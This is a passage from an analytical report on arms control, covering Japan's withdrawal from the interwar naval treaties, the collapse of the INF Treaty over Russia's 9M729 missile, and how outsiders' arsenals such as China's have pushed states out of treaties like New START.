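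American shipbuilding helps explain why Japan left when it did. Until 1933 the United States had not built up to its treaty limits. A 1930 bill would have authorised about 240,000 tons of new ships to reach treaty strength by 1936, but Congress did not act on it. Andrade shows that President Herbert Hoover also opposed such programmes. On 12 September 1931, six days before the attack in Manchuria, the chairman of the House Appropriations Committee talked to Hoover and then told reporters that "no wars are in sight".

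The actual ratios at sea were therefore better for Japan than the treaty ratios. This began to change when Franklin Roosevelt became president in 1933. He ordered nearly a quarter of a billion dollars' worth of naval construction, and the next year persuaded Congress to authorise more than a hundred ships and a thousand aircraft over eight years. These programmes were legal, but Japanese officers could now see the American fleet growing towards its full allowance. In January 1936 the Japanese spokesman said that American building up to the treaty limits was causing uneasiness in Japan.

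But American building was a poor reason to end the limits, because they also capped the American fleet. And the Fleet Faction had rejected the 60 per cent ratio more than ten years before Roosevelt's programmes, so the new ships probably strengthened its existing case.

Political scientist Lionel Fatton tries to explain why the cabinet gave in to the navy. *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System* (2017) argues that the navy was acting rationally as an institution. Its duty was to oppose limits that endangered national security, and by the mid-1930s it had grounds to think the treaty limits did. The government was supposed to weigh this against diplomacy, but Fatton argues that it failed to because of flaws in civil-military relations dating from the early Meiji era (which began in 1868). According to Meiji University's *Workshop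 with Dr. Lionel Fatton* (2017), he thinks the American threat was limited and the government overreacted to it. In a later book, he adds that the navy convinced policymakers that the United States was inherently hostile.

There is good evidence for the flaws. In 1921 Tomosaburo Kato was already considering appointing civilian navy ministers and putting the General Staff firmly under the minister, because he disliked having to overrule the service he led. But the same arrangements existed in 1922 and 1930, when Japanese governments accepted limits that the General Staff opposed, so the flaws cannot by themselves explain why Japan later left the treaties. Tomosaburo made up for them in 1922 through his personal authority, and Hamaguchi did so in 1930 with help from the emperor, Saionji and the public. After the assassinations and the purge, nobody with comparable support was willing to try.

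A different explanation is that Japan left because it found the ratio humiliating. In 1919 the Western powers refused to put racial equality into the League of Nations Covenant, and in 1924 the United States banned Japanese immigration. Matsudaira told an American diplomat in 1934 that resentment of the immigration law was the real cause of Japanese hostility to the ratio. Roosevelt dismissed this as "a smoke screen".

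Oh points out that the timing does not fit a simple version of this argument, because Japan accepted the London Treaty after both insults. He argues that in the 1920s Japanese leaders sought status through restraint, because keeping the treaties placed Japan among the leading civilised powers. After the Depression discredited those leaders, others sought status through a larger navy. The pursuit of status explains the demand for parity better than the 70 per cent calculation does, especially as the Japanese spokesman said in 1936 that his country did not intend to build up to the American and British level. Yet in Oh's account the Depression and the change of leaders mostly explain why Japan changed course. The wish for status was there throughout, so it explains the form of Japan's demand better than its timing.

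The change in domestic politics best explains the timing. In the repeated game earlier in the report, a state leaves when it expects to do better without the treaty. Hamaguchi judged in 1930 that Japan would lose an arms race, and American industry was still far larger in 1934. Japan left because the people who had made that judgement were dead, retired or afraid, and their replacements either disagreed or cared more about other things.

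The British and American governments made little effort to keep Japan in the treaties. They believed they could win a naval arms race, and neither Roosevelt nor the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, put his prestige behind the second London conference. But the Japanese delegation would have accepted nothing less than parity, and it is hard to see how either leader could have conceded that after Japan's invasion of Manchuria.

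### How much did they cheat before leaving?

The known violations of the tonnage limits were small. Together, the two American carriers described earlier were overweight by about 4 per cent of the total American allowance for carriers. If all of Japan's heavy cruisers had been 20 per cent overweight like the *Atago*, which goes well beyond what the evidence shows, their true tonnage would have been 72 per cent of the American ceiling instead of 60. That would have given the Japanese navy the ratio it wanted in heavy cruisers, though through heavier ships rather than more of them.

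Japan could not have done the same with battleships. Closing the gap there meant building at least one whole extra ship, and Japan had to leave the treaties to do that.

### What they built afterwards

On 1 January 1937, the first day without the treaties, Britain laid down two new battleships. The United States began one that October, and Japan began the *Yamato* in November. The *Yamato* displaced about 64,000 tons, nearly twice what the Washington Treaty had allowed, and had 18-inch guns. Japan had started designing it while the treaty was in force, which was legal, and hoped that a few exceptionally powerful ships would make up for having a smaller fleet.

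The United States could now fortify its Pacific islands. It was also building submarines and carriers with twice the range of the older ones. In July 1940 Congress authorised about 1.3 million more tons of warships, over four times Japan's old ceiling for battleships, though more because of the fall of France than because of Japan's exit. Tomosaburo Kato had expected Japan to lose a shipbuilding race with the United States.

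The U.S. Naval Institute's history argues that the long fight over ratios also harmed the Japanese navy by fixing its admirals' attention on a single great battle. They spent too much on the *Yamato* class and too little on intelligence and defence against submarines. American admirals, short of money and without forward bases, had to find new ways to use carriers and submarines.

After the war the American naval historian Samuel Eliot Morison blamed the treaties for leaving Guam and the Philippines defenceless. Andrade disagrees, arguing that Congress probably would not have paid for the bases or the ships even without the treaties. Many Japanese who had lived through the war came to regret the treaties' end. While the limits lasted, Japan had prospered and grown stronger relative to its rivals.

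## How did the treaty on intermediate-range missiles break down?

The INF Treaty ended after the United States withdrew from it. By the American account, Russia had secretly built a banned missile while it was still a party.

The treaty grew out of the Soviet deployment of SS-20 missiles in the 1970s. Each could hit most NATO countries from Soviet territory with three nuclear warheads, and NATO had nothing comparable in Western Europe. In 1979, according to the Congressional Research Service, the allies decided to station 572 new American missiles there and to negotiate at the same time. In 1987, Washington and Moscow agreed to ban ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. They destroyed 2,692 missiles, of which 1,846 were Soviet. Inspections ended in May 2001.

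Some details of the treaty became important in the later dispute. It did not limit missiles on ships or aircraft, and a party could test such missiles on land from a fixed launcher that it used only for tests. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before its fuel ran out, even if its actual flights were shorter. If one missile was illegal, every missile of that type was too.

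### Two kinds of test

*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, from November 2018, is the fullest public account of the violation. Coats said that Russia probably began developing the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile, by the mid-2000s. It gave the work to Novator, a design bureau that was then developing similar but legal missiles. Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one.

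An observer could take either kind of test for something legal, because a long flight from a fixed launcher looks like a test of a naval missile and a short flight from a truck looks like a test of a permitted army missile. Together, the tests gave Russia a missile that could fly a banned distance and a mobile launcher that could fire it. If Russia meant the missile for land use from the start, the exemption for naval missiles never applied and the long flights were illegal too.

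The American charge therefore depends on whether the same missile made both kinds of flight. Coats said that it did, but his statement included no tracking data or photographs that outsiders could check. His account was also more complicated than earlier American descriptions. An Obama administration official had described a missile "flight-tested as a ground-launched cruise-missile system" to banned ranges, which sounds like long flights from a mobile launcher, though the official may have been simplifying.

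### From the first test to the American exit

The dates in this table come from Coats and the Congressional Research Service.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2008 | Russia begins flight tests at Kapustin Yar |
| Late 2011 | The Obama administration tells members of Congress about its concerns |
| May 2013 | American officials raise the matter privately with Russia |
| January 2014 | The United States briefs its NATO allies |
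| July 2014 | The State Department publicly accuses Russia |
| December 2016 | Russia deploys the missile |
| November 2017 | The United States names it as the 9M729 |
| 20 October 2018 | President Trump announces that the United States will withdraw |
| 23 January 2019 | Russia puts the missile's canister on display |
| 2 February 2019 | The United States gives formal notice |
| 2 August 2019 | The treaty ends |

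American intelligence knew about the tests in 2008 but did not know what kind of missile Russia was testing. Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department's senior arms control official, told Congress in 2015 that the United States "simply did not know until later in the test series" that the missile was ground-launched. If the government had enough evidence by late 2011, detection took about three years, not much longer than for the Krasnoyarsk radar.

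Two Republican senators asked whether the administration had kept quiet to protect New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, while the Senate was debating it. Gottemoeller's explanation accounts for the time analysts needed to identify the missile, but not for why the administration, having told Congress in 2011, waited until 2013 to confront Russia and until 2014 to tell its allies.

### Secret evidence

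The United States was probably slower to make its case publicly because it needed to protect intelligence sources. It privately gave Russia the coordinates of the tests, the names of the companies involved and Russia's own designation for the launcher's chassis, but it did not publicly name the missile until 2017. Coats said that Russian officials kept demanding more information to find out how the United States had detected the violation. They could have used details of the evidence to work out which satellites, signal intercepts or agents to guard against.

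The method of testing made the evidence harder to publish. The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) suggests this is partly why the Obama administration never released a "smoking gun". A photograph of one launch would not have proved a violation. Officials would have had to show both kinds of flight and explain how they knew that both used the same missile, and that explanation was presumably the most sensitive part.

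Without the missile's name, outside experts had to guess which one was meant. Some suspected the R-500, a shorter-range cruise missile, and others a naval missile that Russia had tested from the wrong launcher. Russian officials complained that Washington had offered no proof. In October 2018 even NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, would say only that a violation was "the most plausible assessment". The allies fully endorsed the American finding that December, after Trump had announced the withdrawal, so their united pressure came too late to be part of a long effort to save the treaty.

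Once the United States named the 9M729, Russia stopped denying that the missile existed. Naming it earlier might have won this concession sooner. But disclosing a secret Russian designation can reveal where the information came from, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether Washington was too careful.

### Was Russia's denial credible?

Russia first answered in 2013 that it had investigated the matter and considered the case closed. After November 2017 it said that the 9M729 was an upgraded missile for the Iskander-M, a legal short-range system. Sergey Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, said that Russia had fired the missile to its maximum range on 18 September 2017 and that it had flown less than 480 kilometres.

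In January 2019 the Russian military showed the canister of the 9M729 to foreign attachés and journalists, and said the missile was slightly longer than the permitted 9M728 because it had a larger warhead and guidance system. American and NATO officials stayed away, arguing that nobody could judge the missile's range from its canister. They were right, and nobody could judge it from a short flight either, because a cruise missile can land before its fuel runs out. According to Coats, Russia never answered questions about the long flights from the fixed launcher, which were central to the American case.

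The best public evidence has come from the war in Ukraine. Ukrainian officials say that Russia fired the 9M729 twice in 2022, 23 times between August and October 2025 and at least four times on 17 February 2026, according to *Ukraine images indicate Russia used missile at heart of nuclear pact collapse*, an early 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times. The missile analyst Jeffrey Lewis and specialists at Janes, a defence intelligence company, examined photographs of debris, some of it marked "9M729", and thought it very probably came from that missile.

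Ukrainian prosecutors say that one missile flew more than 1,200 kilometres before it killed five people in a village near Lviv on 5 October 2025. Reuters could not verify where or when the photographs of the debris were taken. But Lviv is more than 500 kilometres from any territory Russia holds, so a 9M729 that landed there would have exceeded the treaty's 500-kilometre limit unless Russia fired it from Belarus.

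This still does not prove how far the missile could fly while the treaty was in force, because Russia was free to extend the missile's range after the treaty ended in August 2019. But together with Russia's silence about the long test flights, it makes the American account much more likely than the Russian one.

### Russia's charges against the United States

Russia accused the United States of violating the treaty in three ways. One charge concerned the missiles that the United States used as targets in missile-defence tests. The Hera target, for example, used motors from retired Minuteman II missiles and flew about 1,000 kilometres. The charge is weak because the treaty covered only missiles that a party had tested or deployed to deliver weapons, and the targets never carried warheads. The treaty also expressly allowed the use of old rocket stages for research.

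Russia also said that armed drones were cruise missiles. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an "unmanned, self-propelled vehicle" that stays up mainly through aerodynamic lift, and a large armed drone seems to fit. The Congressional Research Service unconvincingly suggests that a drone may not count as unmanned because a pilot controls it from the ground. A better American argument is that a drone releases its weapons and returns to base, whereas a cruise missile destroys itself. The treaty's wording gave Russia some support, but it is hard to believe that the negotiators of 1987 meant to ban reusable aircraft.

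Russia's most serious charge concerned Aegis Ashore, a land-based missile-defence system whose site in Romania became operational in May 2016. The system uses a version of the Mk-41 launcher, which on ships can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles as well as interceptors. The United States replied that the land version lacked the software and equipment to fire Tomahawks. It also argued that a launcher broke the treaty only if it was for a ground-launched cruise missile, and that the Tomahawk was by then a naval weapon.

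The United States had the better legal argument, but Russia had reason to worry. Unlike some earlier arms agreements, the INF Treaty did not require visible differences between similar systems with different purposes, so Russia had to rely heavily on American assurances. *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* (Liang, 2025) reports that the American army has since put a variant of the Mk-41 into Typhon, a mobile system that fires Tomahawks from land. Typhon shows that engineers could adapt the design, though not that the launchers in Romania could fire Tomahawks without new equipment.

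Even a valid charge would not have made the 9M729 legal unless Russia had openly invoked it to suspend or end the treaty.

### The Special Verification Commission

The treaty set up a Special Verification Commission to settle questions about compliance. Either party could call a meeting, and the other had to attend. But the commission did not meet from 2000 until November 2016, more than three years after the United States first confronted Russia about the missile. The United States called another meeting in December 2017, after identifying the missile as the 9M729. Neither meeting resolved the dispute.

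Calling the commission in 2013 would probably not have changed Russia's answer about the 9M729, because Russia had already rejected the American evidence in other private meetings. Some analysts had hoped that the commission would make the argument more technical and less political. The United States could have listed suspicious tests, Russia could have supplied its flight data, and experts could have compared the two. But this would have worked only if Russia had been willing to discuss the tests honestly.

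The commission might have done more about Russia's complaints. The parties could have agreed that the treaty did not cover reusable drones, and the United States could have altered the launchers in Romania so that inspectors could tell them apart from the naval version. These steps would have removed a real concern or, if Russia was only using the complaints as cover, made that more obvious.

According to press reports, Russia offered in Geneva on 15 January 2019 to display the 9M729 missile and demonstrate its range. In exchange, the United States would show that the launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. American officials refused. They wanted Russia to destroy the missile, its launchers and the supporting infrastructure, because no inspection could confirm how far the missile could fly. That was a good reason to reject the Russian demonstration as proof of compliance, but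 not to leave the question of the launchers in Romania unsettled.

### Why did Russia not simply leave?

Russia could have withdrawn with six months' notice, and its officials considered it. Arms Control Wonk's *How the INF Treaty died* records that by March 2005 the defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, had sounded out his American counterpart about withdrawal. In 2007 Ivanov told the next American defence secretary, Robert Gates, that Russia wanted to leave the treaty to counter missiles in neighbouring countries, including China.

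Coats thought Russia stayed in the treaty to keep the United States bound by it while Russia armed. In the repeated game, this is the advantage of cheating over leaving.

Russia's military gain from the violation is less clear. In 2015 Russian ships in the Caspian Sea fired cruise missiles more than 1,500 kilometres into Syria, so Russia already had legal weapons with a similar range. The American defence secretary, James Mattis, said in 2017 that the violation would not give Russia a "significant military advantage".

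But ground-launched missiles are cheaper and easier to hide. Rose (2017), in *Statement of The Honorable Frank A. Rose*, pointed out that the hunt for Iraq's mobile Scud missiles had probably destroyed none of them, and Russia is far larger than Iraq. He also suspected rivalry between the armed services, since the Russian navy and air force were buying their own intermediate-range missiles and the army might have wanted some too. Both motives are plausible, but they are American inferences, since Russian officials denied that the programme existed and so could hardly explain why they had started it.

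### The American decision to withdraw

In December 2017 the Trump administration announced that it would continue diplomacy, impose economic penalties on organisations involved in making the missile and begin research on an American one. The administration said this research would not violate the treaty, and that it would end the penalties and the research if Russia returned to compliance.

Ten months later Trump announced the withdrawal, citing the Russian violation and the fact that the treaty did not bind China. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo then gave Russia sixty days, until early February 2019, to comply.

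Leaving the treaty freed the United States to build intermediate-range missiles, but it also made Russia's 9M729 missile legal. A similar concern had helped keep the United States in the ABM Treaty, since leaving would have let the Soviet Union legally finish the Krasnoyarsk radar. But by late 2018 Russia had already deployed several battalions of the 9M729, so the United States had less to lose by leaving.

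### Deployments since 2019

After the American withdrawal, President Vladimir Putin promised not to deploy intermediate-range missiles in any region until American ones arrived there. The United States and NATO rejected the offer almost immediately, because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. According to Liang, the United States told its allies in 2019 that Russia had four battalions of these missiles, and outside analysts think Russia may have formed a fifth since then.

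In October 2020 Putin proposed inspections to confirm that there were no 9M729 missiles in Kaliningrad, Russia's territory between Poland and Lithuania. In return he wanted inspections of the Aegis Ashore sites in Romania and Poland. The United States said in early 2022 that it was willing to discuss limits and transparency, but it broke off the talks after Russia invaded Ukraine.

The American army took Typhon to the Philippines for exercises in 2024 and to Australia in July 2025. On 4 August 2025 Russia announced the end of its moratorium, citing these deployments. It said it would base future decisions on an analysis of Western missile activities, according to Meduza's *Russia ends unilateral moratorium on deploying intermediate- and shorter-range missiles* (2025). The announcement probably changed little, since Russia had fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik,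 at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro nine months earlier.

Russia appears to have developed the Oreshnik missile from the RS-26, which a gap in the INF Treaty allowed it to test at intermediate range. The treaty defined a new ballistic missile's range as the longest distance it had flown in a test. In May 2012 Russia flew the RS-26 about 5,800 kilometres, just beyond the treaty's upper limit, and then twice flew it about 2,050 kilometres. The long flight put the missile outside the treaty, and the United States never declared it a violation. The chief American negotiator, Maynard Glitman, had acknowledged to the Senate in 1988 that the rules allowed this.

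*Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus* (Lewis, 2025) reports the US claim that Russia based the Oreshnik on the RS-26, and estimates that the Oreshnik can carry several warheads about 3,500 kilometres. If the US claim is right, Russia did much of the work on an intermediate-range missile legally while the ban was still in force.

President Alexander Lukashenko announced on 18 December 2025 that the Oreshnik had arrived in Belarus. Lewis and two colleagues used satellite images to identify a former airfield five kilometres from the Russian border as the likely site. Centrum.cz's *Zelenskyj varuje* notes that a site so close to Russia adds almost nothing to the missile's reach, and concludes that the deployment's purpose is political. In September 2026 Ukraine's military intelligence chief said that units of a Russian missile brigade linked to the Oreshnik were in Belarus. Nobody has publicly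 confirmed how many launchers are there or whether they have complete missiles.

In 2024 the Biden administration agreed to station Tomahawks and hypersonic missiles in Germany from 2026, but Trump cancelled the deployment in May 2026. Kommersant attributes the cancellation to a quarrel with the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, over Iran. ntv's *Streichen USA "Tomahawks" für Deutschland aus Rücksicht auf Moskau?* (2026) cites a media report that the Pentagon was worried about provoking Russia.

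In July 2026 Merz announced that Germany would buy Tomahawks and Typhon launchers instead. The agreement did not include American crews, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Germany strikes deal with U.S. to buy long-range Tomahawk missiles, Merz says* (2026). According to Kommersant, the weapons should arrive by the end of the decade, as part of a German programme worth about €12 billion. Germany also plans to work with Britain to develop a ground-launched hypersonic missile with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres.

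## When do outsiders' weapons drive members out of a treaty?

President Trump gave two reasons for leaving the INF Treaty. Russia had a banned missile, the 9M729, and China was not bound by the treaty's limits because it had never joined. A treaty between two states can lose value to both of them as a third state arms, even if both comply.

### How a third state changes the calculation

In the repeated game earlier in the report, a state received c per period from a treaty that held and p once everyone was arming. Suppose now that an outsider has x units of weapons. Each unit costs the state a per period while the treaty binds it, and a smaller amount, b, once it is free to build what it likes. The state gets c − ax inside the treaty and p − bx outside, so it gains by leaving when

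x > (c − p)/(a − b)

Let c = 3 and p = 1 as before, with a = 0.5 and b = 0.3 (again, invented numbers). The state should leave once the outsider has more than 10 units. If the banned weapons worked better against the outsider, so that b was 0.1, the threshold would fall to 5. If they did not help at all, a would equal b and the state would never gain by leaving, however much the outsider armed.

If the other member starts cheating and c drops from 3 to 2, the threshold in the first example falls from 10 to 5. A withdrawal can also prompt the other member to build more weapons, which lowers p and makes leaving less attractive. Perkovich points out in *No Losers*, for example, that weapons the United States builds to counter China will prompt Russia to build more.

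An outsider's arsenal therefore justifies leaving a treaty only if the treaty also stops the member from responding well. A government that wants to leave for other reasons has an incentive to cite the outsider's weapons without showing that the treaty prevents a good response. Its behaviour, such as whether it tried to change the terms first and what it built after leaving, can help show whether the outsider was its real reason.

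### China and the INF Treaty

When the two superpowers finished destroying their intermediate-range missiles in 1991, few other states had any. According to Anderson and Nelson's *The INF Treaty* (2019), a 1999 American intelligence report listed five other countries that were pursuing missiles with ranges of 1,000 to 5,500 kilometres. Of the five, only China had deployed them. By 2017 six states had such missiles. China had four types, including one that its official media called an "aircraft carrier killer". It also had six types with ranges of 500 to 1,000 kilometres.

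Russia complained first. At a conference in Munich in 2007, Vladimir Putin said that many countries now had these missiles and only Russia and the United States had to do without them. He named six countries, including Iran, Pakistan and North Korea. He did not name China, though his defence minister mentioned it to the Americans in private. Russia asked the United States to end the treaty jointly. The United States declined, but that October the two governments urged other states at the United Nations to discuss making the ban global. China and the others were uninterested or opposed, since they would have had to give up missiles they relied on, while the United States and Russia had already destroyed theirs.

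Russia had probably begun developing the 9M729 by the mid-2000s, before it invited other countries to join the ban. This makes it doubtful that Russia decided to cheat after that appeal failed, as Anderson and Nelson write. Its neighbours' missiles may still have been a motive, but a missile that Russia denied having could do little to deter China.

The best-known statement of the China problem in Washington came from Admiral Harry Harris, the commander of American forces in the Pacific, who told Congress in 2017 that China had more than 2,000 ballistic and cruise missiles. Brookes (2019) reports in *The INF Treaty* that about 95 per cent of the missiles in China's Rocket Force would have violated the treaty if China had been a party. Mark Esper, a later defence secretary, said that up to 80 per cent of China's inventory fell in the banned range, according to Huang in *The US breaks free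 of its nuclear treaty with Russia*.

These figures show how much China would have lost by joining the treaty, but not how much the United States lost by staying in it. The treaty left the United States free to put intermediate-range missiles on ships and aircraft. In Vaddi and Perkovich (2019), *Statement on the INF Treaty and Recommendations for Managing the Fallout*, George Perkovich argued that such missiles would be enough if the United States needed a military answer to Russia, and both researchers thought that leaving would not improve American security in the Pacific. Supporters of land-based missiles argued that ships and aircraft would be increasingly vulnerable in a war near China. The treaty restricted the American response, but experts disagreed about how much that mattered.

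Sources disagree about whether China or Russian cheating weighed more in the American withdrawal. Huang, a newspaper columnist, thinks China was the main target all along. Pranay Vaddi, who was less sympathetic to the withdrawal, also said the administration had named China as a key reason. Trump himself said he might give up the missiles if Russia and China both agreed to do so. But in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, Thomas DiNanno (2026), an American under secretary of state, attributed the exit to Russian violations alone. He was also making a case there against China's nuclear build-up, so it would have suited him to mention China as a reason, though an official defending a withdrawal will naturally prefer to blame the party that broke the treaty.

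Neither Russian cheating nor China's missile buildup seems to have been enough alone to make the United States withdraw. It stayed in the treaty for many years while China built up its missiles, and for more than four years after publicly accusing Russia of cheating. The two reasons are more convincing together, because Russian cheating took away most of what the treaty gave the United States in Europe and left largely a restriction on American forces in Asia. The American army later deployed its new Typhon launcher to the Philippines and Australia, which suggests that the restriction had mattered.

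### Small states' missiles and the ABM Treaty

The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 even though Russia was complying with it. The outsiders this time were much weaker states, mainly North Korea and Iran. The American government feared they would develop missiles that could reach the United States.

President Clinton had first tried to amend the treaty. In January 2000, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, his negotiators proposed a protocol that would let each side build a limited defence of its whole territory. The American version would have a site in Alaska and 100 interceptors, the number the treaty already allowed. The negotiators admitted that this system would violate the treaty as it stood, but promised it would not weaken Russia's deterrent. Russia did not accept the changes.

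In May 2001 President Bush called for moving "beyond the constraints of the 30-year old ABM Treaty". Putin asked which provisions stopped the United States from countering the threats it perceived, and offered to work with the Americans against those threats. American officials could not give him details of the missile defence system they had in mind. When the two presidents met in Texas that November, Russia still wanted to keep the treaty, or at least some limits on missile defences. Bush preferred to leave, either jointly with Russia or alone, and gave notice of withdrawal the next month.

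The United States had some reason to fear small states, since North Korea had fired a long-range rocket over Japan in 1998. But North Korea did not flight-test an intercontinental missile until 2017, and the first American plan for an emergency defence in Alaska involved no more than five interceptors, which a revised treaty could have allowed. Bush also wanted to test weapons at sea and in the air, which the treaty banned outright, and Perkovich thinks the withdrawal partly reflected a belief that defence could come to dominate offence. The outsiders' missiles explain why the United States wanted some missile defence, but not why it wanted no limits. However, Russia had refused the Clinton amendments, which weakened the argument for trying again to amend the treaty.

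Putin called the withdrawal a "mistake" but said it did not threaten Russian security, because Russian missiles could overcome any new defence. On 14 June 2002, the day after the treaty ended, Russia withdrew from START II, an agreement to reduce long-range nuclear weapons that had never come into force. A more serious response came in 2018, when Putin unveiled several new nuclear weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed torpedo, and presented them as an answer to American missile defences. DiNanno later complained that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, did not cover the cruise missile or the torpedo.

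The United States left a treaty to build defences against the missiles of small states, and those defences also gave China, a much larger outsider, another reason to expand its arsenal. Perkovich lists American nuclear, conventional and perhaps cyber forces among the threats that China's expansion is meant to survive, and expects China to cite missile defences in any talks. China might have built more missiles even without the American defences.

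### Who was missing from New START?

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. The parties could extend it only once and did so in 2021. It expired on 5 February 2026. By then, the two countries had complained about different outsiders.

Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, he demanded an end to American support for Ukraine and said that arms control talks would also have to include France and Britain. Russia stopped sending data on its forces, and the United States then stopped sending its own. Inspections had already ended in 2020 because of the pandemic. The State Department judged that Russia stayed close to the treaty's limits afterwards, though it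 may have gone slightly over the warhead limit in 2024.

Russia seems to have used French and British nuclear forces as a convenient reason to suspend New START. Those forces had been outside the treaty from the start, and Russia had signed and extended it anyway. The war in Ukraine changed Russia's position, because Russia was unwilling to let American inspectors into its nuclear bases while the United States was arming its enemy.

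The American complaint about China is better supported. China had about 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 by early 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). DiNanno expected more than 1,000 by 2030. He called a treaty with only one nuclear rival "simply inappropriate in 2026". Two days earlier, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had said that arms control without China was impossible, according to Kimball's *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach* (2026).

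This worry persisted under President Biden. In June 2024 Vaddi, by then a senior arms control official, warned that the United States might need more deployed weapons in the coming years if its adversaries' arsenals kept growing, though he had earlier criticised the INF withdrawal. A ceiling that allowed enough weapons to deter Russia may not allow enough to deter Russia and China together.

DiNanno also claimed that China had used American and Russian restraint as an opportunity to expand its arsenal. A low ceiling does make it cheaper for an outsider to catch up, but even 1,000 Chinese warheads would be fewer than the 1,550 that the United States could deploy under New START, and the United States had thousands in total. If China was mainly trying to protect its missiles from attack, as Perkovich suggests, it might have expanded faster without the treaty.

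The growth of China's arsenal is a weaker explanation for what the United States did in New START's last months. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump said this sounded like a good idea but never formally answered. In January 2026 he told the *New York Times* that "if it expires, it expires", according to NTI. He also said in that interview that he would make a deal with Russia without the Chinese (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*).

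Another year of restraint would have done the United States little harm. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the country could load weapons onto bombers within days or weeks, but that adding warheads to submarines would take many months and expanding the land-based force would take even longer. The United States could have prepared for much of this work while observing the limits. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START, argued that a one-year arrangement would help the United States pursue an agreement with China, according to The Pulse of NH's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*. She also warned that Russia might add warheads faster than the United States could. China's build-up was a good reason not to sign another long treaty with Russia alone, but it did not justify ignoring a short one.

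It is also unclear what terms China would accept. Its ambassador for disarmament, Shen Jian, said the day after the treaty expired that China would not join negotiations "at this stage", and that the two largest powers had to cut first. An equal ceiling of 1,550 would have no effect on China for years, while a freeze at present levels would leave it permanently behind, much like the ratio that Japan rejected in the 1930s.

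### What has followed New START?

Without a treaty, the United States and Russia could nearly double their deployed arsenals, though the Federation of American Scientists thinks a maximum increase is highly unlikely. Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, said in February 2026 that Russia would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did. Later that month, American and Russian officials met in Geneva to discuss a treaty with more members, and the Americans planned to meet Chinese officials the next day, according to Fakti.bg's *Reuters* (2026).

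Little came of these meetings. In October the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, said there was no bilateral dialogue, only occasional conversations at international events. On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement included no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Xi left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts. But Trump said China had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing" to do.

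In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, called the summit a missed opportunity and proposed that the five established nuclear powers freeze the size of their forces. The United States may have let New START go in order to get a better treaty that included China, but by December the United States, Russia and China were still not negotiating limits, either in pairs or together.

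### The landmine ban and Russia

The convention banning anti-personnel mines, which came into force in 1999, had more than 160 members in early 2025. Russia never joined. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania submitted their withdrawals in June 2025, Finland in July and Poland in August. Each took effect six months later, the last in February 2026.

All five countries border Russia and gave the Russian threat as their reason for leaving. There is little sign that it was a pretext. They had different governments, and their parliaments approved the withdrawals by large majorities. Finland had destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012, so leaving meant reversing an expensive decision.

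But the mechanism was different from the one in the nuclear cases. Russia already had a huge stock of mines when these countries joined, and they accepted that imbalance. Since then, x in the formula had hardly changed. The invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made a Russian attack on them seem much more likely, and the heavy use of mines there persuaded their armed forces that mines still worked. Each Russian weapon therefore seemed more dangerous, and mines of their own more useful.

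It is less certain that the ban seriously weakened their defences, because it covers only mines that a person sets off by stepping on them or coming near. Members may still use anti-vehicle mines and charges that a soldier detonates. The withdrawals were also a political signal, since the Polish and Baltic defence ministers said they wanted to show that their countries would use every necessary means to defend themselves. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the treaty.

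The convention's exit clause may have encouraged the five to leave when they did. If a state is at war when its six months' notice runs out, its withdrawal does not take effect until the war ends. A government that thinks it may need mines in a war therefore has to leave while it is still at peace. Ukraine could not use the clause because it was already at war. In July 2025 it announced instead that it was suspending the convention, which the text does not provide for, and several other members objected.

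### Can a treaty make room for outsiders?

Britain, the United States and Japan anticipated this problem in the London Naval Treaty of 1930. France and Italy had not accepted its limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and Britain worried about what they might build. The escalator clause, Article 21, allowed a party to exceed its limits in response to building by outsiders. That party had to tell the other two how much it would add and why, and each of them could then make a proportionate increase.

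This kept the treaty in force, but if Britain enlarged its fleet in response to France, Japan and the United States could enlarge theirs too. The parties used the clause sparingly. In July 1936, less than six months before the treaty expired, Britain invoked it to keep about 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it would otherwise have had to scrap.

The second London treaty had a more dangerous outsider, Japan, which had walked out before the United States, Britain and France signed in March 1936. The treaty limited the size and guns of individual ships but not the size of fleets. Battleships could carry guns of up to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 inches if Japan or Italy had not agreed to 14 by April 1937. Japan refused, and the United States then gave its new battleships 16-inch guns. Britain had already ordered 14-inch guns to avoid delaying its own ships, and had to keep them.

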